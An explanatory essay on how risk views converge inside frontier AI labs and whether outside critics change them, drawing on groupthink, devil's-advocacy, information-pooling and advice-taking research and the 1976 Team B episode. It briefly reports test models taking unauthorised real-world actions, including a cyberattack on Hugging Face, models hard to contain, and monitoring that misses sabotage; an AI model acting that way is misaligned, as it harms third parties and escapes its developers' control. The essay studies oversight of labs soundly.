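# Do outside critics change what AI labs believe about risk?

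## How views of risk converge inside an AI lab, and how to tell whether outsiders changed them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The people who build these models also judge how dangerous they are: whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or work against its own developers. Executives use those judgements to help decide what to train and release. Outsiders can rarely check the judgements because most of the evidence is confidential.

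Colleagues who judge risks together can come to hold similar beliefs, which is called epistemic convergence. It can result from shared evidence, or from selection and social pressure, as in groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for a cohesive group's tendency to put agreement ahead of examining alternatives. Labs have tried to correct for this by bringing in outsiders. It is hard to tell whether the outsiders change anything, partly because nobody has measured well what people inside the labs believe.

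### Why colleagues come to agree

Much of the agreement about risk inside a lab exists before anyone starts work there. People who think a lab is reckless mostly don't apply to it, and people who think advanced AI is a fantasy have little reason to. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews lab researchers off the record, described another filter to Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in June 2026. She said that many young people in San Francisco expect AI to take away most workers' economic leverage, and that they join a lab to own a piece of the technology before that happens. People who expect less of AI wouldn't feel that urgency. A friend of Sun's at Berkeley estimated that about half of a PhD cohort had decided to graduate early for lab jobs.

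Once inside a lab, staff see information that outsiders cannot. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in internal tests. Staff who read the same test results should change their views in the same direction, but their friends at universities, who have not read them, will not.

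Pay has a subtler effect, and may influence what staff think they should do about the risk more than how large they think it is. Staff hold equity, and by September 2026 Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing at close to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Shares on that scale could persuade people that the risk is small, but Sun's interviews suggest that many researchers accept the risk and share a reason to carry on, which is that a rival would not stop if their lab did.

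When people leave a lab, its average estimate of risk can change even if nobody changes their mind. If eight of ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 50%, the average is 14%. If those two resign in protest, the average falls to 5%, and the next recruit joins a team in which everybody agrees.

Junior staff also defer to more experienced colleagues, both because they can't check everything themselves and because they know who decides promotions. This deference can raise their estimates of risk as well as lower them. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). If Marks is right, recruits who defer to their bosses become more worried.

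### When agreement is a good sign

A shared view can still be right. Engineers who have all watched a wing crack in a test will agree that the wing is weak, and a visitor who disagrees may seem brave but simply not know about the test.

If agreement inside a lab rests on good evidence, outsiders who see that evidence should mostly come to agree, and staff should give the same answer in an anonymous poll as in a meeting. If it rests on pressure, staff answers will vary more in private than in public, and informed outsiders will stay unconvinced. The same lab can agree because of evidence on one question and because of pressure on another.

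*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 2025 interviews with 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former scientists at frontier labs. The academics were more sceptical than the lab scientists that AI which improves AI would lead to explosive growth. The lab scientists may have seen better models, or the labs may have hired people who already expected such growth, and it is hard to tell which from outside. On raw capability, the events of 2026 favour the first explanation. Mills notes, for instance, that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such events are much weaker evidence that insiders judge the danger correctly, or that they are right to keep building.

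### How much opinion varies

People who work on AI safety agree less than their reputation suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers 17 interviews with safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how human-level AI would arrive and what might go wrong. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven people accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, while four did not. When asked about the field's mistakes, several complained that it was insular and lacked independent thought.

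The interviewer picked people partly for diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the spread of views. But everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older and generally more pessimistic organisation. Both of these would narrow the spread. The interviewees were safety experts in general, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about any one lab.

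Sun's reporting, which is closer to the labs, suggests that researchers share a few premises but draw a wide range of conclusions from them. Almost every researcher Sun spoke to, whatever their politics, expected AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years, and a 10% chance that AI kills everyone was "not an uncommon belief". But some were building towards an age of abundance, some thought the technology inevitable, and a small group seemed not to mind if AIs ended up in charge. Field and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of their 25 interviewees, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it.

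Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, thinks the two labs differ. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks and race anyway. Two Anthropic researchers confirmed parts of his account. Nolan reported that one of them, the alignment lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. By November, Mills's sources described a split inside both companies between people who think the control problem can be fixed and people who want to stop training new models. Several also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which seems to conflict with Marks's remark about seniority. Both could be true if senior researchers worry and executives do not, or if executives worry too but carry on regardless.

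There are few numbers on what lab employees believe about risk, and they are poor. In July 2026 employees of several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. A copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These counts are a poor measure of opinion within the labs because the signatories chose themselves. Anthropic's chief executive was among them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing was therefore little sign of dissent, although 267 people withheld their names.

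An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, seems to bear directly on pressure to conform. It found that 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so an employee who doubted a sales claim counts the same as one who feared a catastrophe. "AI workers" is also a far larger group than the staff of frontier labs.

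Anthropic questioned some of its staff for a risk report on its Opus 4.6 model, and xAI's safety policy mentions possibly surveying employees on future developments in AI. Few companies promise much more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and scored eight of them at 10% or lower for encouraging staff to speak up. No one seems to have published a confidential survey of a representative sample of one lab's staff, repeated over time. Without one, claims that a lab does or doesn't suffer from groupthink rest on interviews and leaks.

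### Three ways in, and what makes an outsider independent

AI labs hear outside opinion in three main ways. A lab can appoint an advisory panel, whose advice it is usually free to ignore. It can set up structured disagreement, in which people argue opposing sides under agreed rules or make forecasts that can be scored against later events. Or its staff can engage with researchers and reviewers who already disagree, by answering published criticism or by opening the lab's risk assessments to an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk.

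Through any of these channels, an outsider helps most when their mistakes differ from the lab's. Suppose a lab and an outsider each estimate some risk, neither leans systematically high or low, and their errors are typically the same size. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of the two estimates has an expected squared error of $(1+\rho)/2$ times the lab's own. Averaging therefore halves the expected squared error if the errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), but reduces it by only a tenth if $\rho = 0.8$, which might describe two people who trained together and read the same papers.

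Less expert outsiders can therefore be more useful than they seem. If an outsider's errors are unrelated to the lab's but typically twice as large, giving the two estimates equal weight would make the result worse than the lab's own. Giving the outsider's estimate a fifth of the weight would cut the expected squared error by 20%, twice the reduction from adding the like-minded expert's estimate. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real correlations.

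*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community as a close-knit network with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and some risk of monoculture. Its members move between labs, nonprofits and universities, and an outside reviewer may share training, funders and friends with people at the lab. Research on the subject has also relied partly on these networks. Field and colleagues found 10 of their 25 interviewees through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme for safety researchers.

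Paul Christiano ran alignment research at OpenAI before joining its board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing that "most people could die" if humanity loses control of superintelligence, so he isn't complacent about the risk. A former insider like him can disagree sharply with a lab's decisions, but may be less likely to question an assumption that everyone in the field absorbed at the same time.

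A lab choosing which outsiders to listen to could find support for almost any view of risk in the wider field. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, nearly 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns. Most wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI, and few wrote about apocalypse. Yet *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites another large survey in which roughly 40% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. The first survey recorded the concerns researchers raised unprompted, while the second asked them for probabilities.

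### Four levels of effect

Suppose a lab drafts a risk report, a document in which it argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose, and puts the chance that its new model causes a catastrophe at 1%. An outside reviewer objects that the lab's monitoring would miss most attempts at sabotage. The objection can have four levels of effect:

- Nothing changes. The lab thanks the reviewer and publishes the draft as it stood.
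- The published argument changes. The lab adds a page that admits the gap in its monitoring and explains why it still believes 1%.
- The stated estimate of risk changes. The lab raises its figure to 3% and releases the model on the planned day.
- A decision changes. The lab holds the model back for two months while engineers rebuild the monitoring.

A lab doesn't have to go through these in order. It might delay the release to avoid a bad headline while everyone inside still believes the risk is 1%. It might also raise its estimate to 3% without changing its plans, because its rules only block a release at 5%. The decision matters most to the public, but the stated estimate is usually better evidence of what the lab believes.

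### Who caused the change?

Even when a change is clear, the outsider may not have caused it. One difficulty is that private beliefs can't be observed, and public statements are an unreliable guide to them. Axios noted that when Hubinger gave the figure of more than 10%, many people took it for a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, though prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years. Published text can also change without any change in belief. An editor can add a critic's caveat just to end an argument, and a lab's lawyers can remove a concern that the whole safety team shares.

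New events make outside influence even harder to identify, because they change the views of insiders and outsiders at the same time. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Nolan reported that this alarmed many researchers at the labs. In September Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote of wondering "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Clark's post came hours before Coxon's resignation letter, which tens of millions of people saw that week, so the letter's publication can't have prompted the post.

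The July statement raises the same puzzle on a larger scale. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how lab founders and chief scientists have taken up the cause of slowing AI down, which was once the cause of sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres. Critics may have persuaded them, or their experience with the models may have, or they may already have been worried and now feel safe saying so. In support of that last possibility, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on lab workers' concerns more than two years earlier. Influence also ran in the other direction, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording.

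A critic's influence is the difference between what a lab did and what it would have done without the critic. Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of delaying its next release after a hacking incident alone, and a 70% chance after the incident and a harsh review. The review raised the chance of a delay by only ten percentage points, but an observer who sees the review and then a delay will tend to give the review all the credit.

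We can't observe what a lab would have believed without a particular critic, but some evidence can suggest that the critic changed its view. The case is stronger if the lab wrote down its estimate before the review, if the change came before any new incident, and if it addresses a specific point that only this critic had made. It is also stronger if rival labs that faced the same events without the same critic kept their views. A lab's acknowledgement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because thanking a reviewer is easy whether or not the review changed anything. Silence is not good evidence that the critic had no effect, since a company may adopt a critic's point and prefer not to say where it came from.

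## Experiments on groupthink, devil's advocates and taking advice

### Janis's model

In *Groupthink*, Irving Janis asked why President Kennedy's advisers, an unusually able group, approved the disastrous invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He blamed the way they worked together, and saw the same pattern in the escalation of the Vietnam War and the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor.

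Outsiders had objected to the Cuban plan. Three officials who were not in Kennedy's group had strong doubts, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, never passed their doubts on. Kennedy did invite Senator William Fulbright to speak against the invasion, but when Fulbright had finished, the president moved to the next item without asking anyone to respond. This was the first of the four levels of effect, in which nothing changes.

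*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's full model of groupthink. In this model, groupthink requires a cohesive group. It becomes more likely if the group is insulated from outsiders, if its leader pushes a favourite option, if it has no methodical way of making decisions, and if its members share a background and an ideology. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members have recently failed or can see no morally acceptable choice.

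Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader, as Rusk did. The group then considers few alternatives, makes little use of experts and has no plan for failure.

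The remedies mostly reverse the conditions. Leaders should ask for objections and withhold their own preferences at first. Members should discuss the problem with trusted colleagues outside the group, occasionally split into subgroups, and hold a "second-chance" meeting after reaching a preliminary consensus. They should also invite outside experts to meetings and encourage them to challenge the group. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) also lists devil's advocates as a remedy. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, Janis cautioned that the remedies were hypothetical.

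### How the model fared

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink, along with reanalyses of historical decisions. Each laboratory study covered only part of the groupthink model.

Experiments gave little support to Janis's view that cohesion is essential to groupthink. Researchers created cohesive groups by, for instance, putting friends together or telling strangers that they were compatible. Cohesion made no difference in two studies, and in three others the members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. Esser also cites a meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies, which found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, but did find hints of harm in large groups held together by personal liking.

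The evidence on leaders is better. In one experiment, teams whose leaders pressed for their own solution suggested fewer alternatives and used fewer of the available facts. In another, when a directive leader named a solution early, teams tended to accept it, but their members agreed with it less in private. Only one laboratory experiment tested insulation from outsiders, the condition that matters most for AI labs. Insulated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions, as Janis would expect, but contrary to his theory, they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often.

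Historical studies support the same conclusion. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions and found that agreement-seeking was associated with faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly with cohesion. Clark McCauley reread Janis's cases and concluded that in two of six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, people had gone along in public without being convinced. An anonymous poll would have exposed their doubts, but it would not have helped in the other four cases, where people had come to share the group's view.

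Aldag and Fuller were harsher than Esser. They knew of no study that had tested the whole model, or whose results all agreed with it. Most of the support came from case studies of fiascos, and people who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. Even the finding about leaders is partly circular, because a group whose leader blocks discussion of alternatives will almost by definition discuss few of them.

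The case for the full groupthink model has not become stronger since 1998, when Esser thought it too early to pass judgement. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions. Two held up, and seven results were significantly in the opposite direction.

Saying that an AI lab suffers from groupthink explains little. There is better evidence for a narrower worry, that a safety team will probably discuss risks less well if the chief executive has already announced a release date, whether or not the staff like one another.

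### Appointed critics

Researchers have tested Janis's devil's advocate separately, usually by comparing three ways of running a meeting. In the consensus method, members talk until they agree. In devil's advocacy, some members draw up a plan and others attack it, without having to offer a better one. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also build a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate.

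In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory experiment on strategic decisions. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and keep working together.

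Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than their average member had done alone, while consensus groups did not. On that evidence, a meeting that aims only at agreement may produce decisions little better than those of a member picked at random.

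The advantage extends beyond students. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner studied fast-advancing middle managers and found that the conflict methods again beat consensus. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry gave better long-term results than the other two methods. Participants also liked it best, which contradicts the earlier finding that people prefer consensus.

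Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to the summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Researchers often compare devil's advocacy with giving people only an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, note that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had both outperformed that approach. Executives who read their own safety team's report and hear nobody argue against it are in much the same position as people given only the expert's recommendation.

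The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate could replace a sincere dissenter. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes the design of one of Nemeth's experiments. Participants considered a compensation case and heard the same arguments from a dissenter who either believed them or had been assigned to make them.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared authentic dissent with three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants did not know what the first advocate really thought, knew that the second agreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third disagreed with it. The authentic dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. Surprisingly, even the advocate known to believe the assigned position did worse, apparently because the role itself weakened the effect. In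 an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of further support for their original view.

Nemeth explained the difference in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, saying that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. An assigned critic has no belief to defend or give up, so colleagues can treat the objections as an exercise.

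Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible. An assigned critic seems better than none, but worse than a sincere one. However, Nemeth's team counted and graded people's ideas, and better ideas don't always lead to a better group decision. A lab that asks an employee to argue that a model is dangerous may still gain something, though probably less than it would from an employee who believes it. The CIA's Team B of 1976 consisted largely of people who believed the case they were making, so it was a test of authentic dissent and the friction that comes with it.

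### Facts that only one person holds

A critic can also help by knowing something nobody else in the room knows. Suppose three people must decide whether to release an AI model. There are seven reasons to hold it back and four to release it, all equally strong. All three people know the four reasons for release and the same one reason to hold the model back. Each person also knows two of the other six reasons, which the others don't know. Before they talk, each therefore knows four reasons for release and three against, and favours release. If they pooled what they knew, they would have seven reasons against and four for, and would hold the model back.

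The numbers come from an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which predicted that discussion would often fail to correct such mistakes. One cause is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know comes up with probability $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$, but a fact known to one person comes up with probability 0.3. On average the meeting hears $4 \times 0.66 \approx 2.6$ reasons to release the model and $0.66 + 6 \times 0.3 \approx 2.5$ reasons to hold it back. The two sides sound about equal, although there are seven reasons for caution and only four for release, and nobody has hidden anything. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias as well, because people tend to bring up facts that favour what they already prefer.

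In one experiment, university students met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the remaining 38 groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Together the members had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that other members might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

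Discussion did not help. In the version where the facts favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Other researchers have since replicated the main result several times. In one later experiment (Winquist and Larson, 1998, *Information pooling*), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members spent more time discussing facts they all knew beforehand, but only the amount of information they discussed that not everyone had known affected the quality of their decisions. An outside reviewer who repeats what a lab's staff already know may therefore add little, even if everybody finds the review persuasive.

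Stasser and Titus had also hoped that disagreement would bring out more facts. In some groups, they gave two members information that favoured B and the other two information that favoured C. Of these groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which everyone's information favoured B. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what they had hoped.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, thought the idea needed a better test, because Stasser and Titus's way of distributing information had only loosely controlled what people preferred. In 2002, some of the same researchers had found that three-person groups solved the problem 50% of the time when each member preferred a different option, 5% of the time when one member dissented, and never when all three agreed. But there were only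 three options, so when all three members disagreed, one of them already preferred the correct option.

In the 2006 experiment, 135 groups of three therefore chose among four job candidates, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even when every member was wrong, and did better still when one member was right. One dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense, and to some extent by making it less one-sided.

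An outside critic can therefore improve a lab's judgement even if the critic is wrong about the risk. If a critic puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and the true figure is 3%, arguing about it may still lead an engineer to mention a test result that nobody else had noticed. So checking whether critics were right will miss some of the good they did.

How well group members know each other may also matter. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups clues to a crime. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When not every member had the critical clues, the groups that did best were made up of acquaintances, or of two acquaintances and one stranger. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. One outsider who joins an established team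 might therefore learn more than a panel of eminent strangers.

### Why people discount advice

Getting an outsider's view into the room is only half the problem, since the people there may hardly move. Psychologists measure this by asking someone to estimate a quantity, such as the calories in an orange, then showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that they move:

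$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it, and 0.5 means that they split the difference.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's opinion when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Information about the adviser's quality was the only unique predictor of how far people moved.

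On average, then, people give even a good-sounding adviser slightly less than equal weight. According to *Seeking advice*, averaging the two estimates is usually the most successful strategy, but people combine them only some of the time. The mean weight can therefore mislead, because 0.37 could mean that everyone moves 37% of the way towards the advice, or that 37% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues try to separate such strategies.

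Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone were equally accurate and made independent errors, two outside opinions should get two-thirds of the weight and eight should get eight-ninths. A lab that goes from two outside reviewers to eight may therefore end up with almost the same estimate.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, use the term "egocentric discounting" for this underweighting of advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but often see only the adviser's conclusion. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they can gain one. An outside reviewer who raises one false alarm might need to be right several times to recover.

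People also give less weight to advice the further it is from their first estimate, which makes it harder to persuade a lab that it is wrong by a factor of ten. Pairs discount advice more than individuals do, because working together makes them more confident. *Trust is a two way street* (2025) finds that advisers who trust the decision-maker are more persuasive, although their trust need not make the advice more accurate. Openly hostile critics may therefore lose influence for reasons unrelated to their arguments.

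Some discounting is sensible, so a weight below 0.5 doesn't prove that a lab is being stubborn. Advice can be careless, misleading or easy to misunderstand, and the lab may have seen evidence that its critic hasn't.

### How large is an update?

Suppose a lab puts the chance of some catastrophe at 2%. An outsider says 20%, and the lab moves to 5%. In percentage points, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{5 - 2}{20 - 2} \approx 0.17.$$

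That looks like a lab that barely listened. But the lab's estimate is now two and a half times as high as before, and many people think about small probabilities in ratios. Log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, capture this. The odds for 2%, 5% and 20% are 1 to 49, 1 to 19 and 1 to 4, so the weight becomes

$$\frac{\ln(1/19) - \ln(1/49)}{\ln(1/4) - \ln(1/49)} \approx \frac{0.95}{2.51} \approx 0.38.$$

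This is close to the average in the meta-analysis, but most of its experiments used ordinary quantities, so the comparison is loose. The halfway point also depends on the scale. Halfway between 2% and 20% is 11% in percentage points but about 6.7% in log-odds. A lab that stopped at 5% would be far short of 11% but fairly close to 6.7%.

The right scale depends on the question. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly the outsider's evidence moved the lab, since independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. To measure how much more expected harm the lab now admits to, percentage points are better, because a three-point rise, such as from 2% to 5%, adds the same expected harm wherever it starts. Anyone who says a lab moved a lot or a little should say which scale they are using.

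Either calculation needs an estimate that the lab wrote down before it heard the advice. Experimenters always have such an estimate, as do the organisers of adversarial collaborations like the one on extinction risk that began in 2022, but companies rarely publish one.

### From student groups to companies

Most of these experiments put students in a room for a short time with a made-up problem. Aldag and Fuller complained that laboratory tests of groupthink had never used real decision-makers and had left out the power relations and political manoeuvring of real organisations. In an AI company, the staff have worked together for years, the leader can promote or dismiss them, and the answer may affect the value of their shares. A student loses nothing by changing an estimate of the calories in an orange, but an executive who raises an estimate of catastrophic risk may have to delay a product.

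Some differences between companies and the groups in these experiments may work in companies' favour. Their staff can write things down, run more tests and return to a question next week, which should help with scattered facts. A lab may also give more weight to an expert reviewer with access to its data than participants gave to a stranger's number on a screen. The results with middle managers suggest that professional experience doesn't remove the benefit of organised conflict, although those managers were working on exercises.

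Evidence from working teams is more discouraging. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of team conflict and found that teams with more disagreement about their task tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. Poor performance may cause some of the disagreement, since failing teams have more to argue about. But colleagues who have fought over a decision must work together the next day, whereas a laboratory group can disband after an hour. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996), which used two samples of top management teams, found that conflict had contradictory effects on decision quality and on how well the team accepted the decisions.

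The experiments also had right answers to check against. Stasser and Titus defined the best candidate as the one with the most good points, and the calorie count of an orange is on record. But nobody can look up the true chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so if a lab ignores good advice, neither the lab nor the adviser may ever learn that the advice was good.

The mechanisms probably apply to AI labs better than the numbers do. In any organisation, a fact that nobody mentions can't affect a decision, and people know their own reasons better than other people's. Participants in experiments moved 37% of the way towards the advice they received, but that figure is not a reliable prediction of how far a lab would move towards its critics. It could easily be lower when money and careers are at stake, and the weight of advice measures changes in estimates, not decisions.

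## Team B and later outside panels on American intelligence estimates

American intelligence agencies have several times let outsiders check their judgement of a danger. They set out such judgements in a National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, a joint document in which any agency can record a dissent. An NIE resembles an AI lab's risk report because most of the evidence behind it is secret and leaders use it to make expensive decisions. Many old NIEs and the outside reviews of them are now public, so historians can compare what the outsiders said with what the agencies wrote next and what happened afterwards.

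### Why the estimates had critics

The most disputed National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of the 1960s and 1970s was the yearly one on Soviet nuclear forces. According to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, the Office of National Estimates, which worked alongside the CIA, merged contributions from the different agencies into one text. The office pushed for agreement and put any dissent it couldn't resolve in the footnotes.

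Some of these estimates were badly wrong. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1970, but it had 1,371 by then. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, had expected no more than 900. Raymond Garthoff, who reviews the record in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, traces the error to an assumption that Soviet leaders would want only enough missiles to deter an attack. Yet the United States, which also wanted to deter an attack, had already decided to build more than 1,000.

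Policymakers also disliked some estimates that were right. In 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, told Congress that a new Soviet missile carried, or soon would carry, several warheads that could hit separate targets. This claim helped his case for an American missile defence system, but the CIA's analysts disagreed with it. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, got the CIA to reword its judgement. After Laird's office objected to another passage, the CIA's director deleted it, and the State Department put it back as a dissent. Within a year or so everyone accepted that the analysts had been right about the warheads.

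By the early 1970s, people who wanted more accurate estimates and people who wanted more convenient ones were both asking for more competition in producing them. William Colby, who became CIA director in 1973, abolished the Office of National Estimates and gave its work to individual officers. Pulcini suggests that Colby hoped to head off a reorganisation by the White House.

### Colby refuses and Bush accepts

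The next push came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford, in which outsiders would study the same evidence as the agencies to see whether they reached the same conclusions.

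The main public account of the episode is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Colby deflected the proposal by suggesting, with the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs, that the board first examine an estimate already under way and then decide what to do. He also ordered an internal review of the CIA's record on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, writes in *Team B* (1986) that the review was damning. The board's executive secretary recalled that it left the next director no choice but to accept the board's plan.

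The board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate and repeated its proposal in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and in June he and the board settled the rules. Ford also had a new reason to agree, because he faced a strong challenge from the right of his party in an election year. Cahn, in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, calls the exercise a sop to that wing. Cahn had been an arms-control official under President Carter and was critical of the project, but Pulcini also thinks the challenge made Ford give in. The poor internal review and the election both helped the board, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

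### Three panels and a short deadline

Bush set up three outside panels, known as B Teams. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives. All three had access to the same data as the government's analysts, who had already begun that year's estimate and became "Team A". "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, which Pipes led.

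Before starting, Pipes asked CIA officials whether the panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative to the official one. They told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make the strongest case he could. A devil's advocate gets much the same instruction, but Pipes and most of the people he chose already believed the case. He took two members from a list the CIA had drawn up and picked seven himself. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had recently retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency and had been one of the estimates' harshest critics. Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms-control official, also joined.

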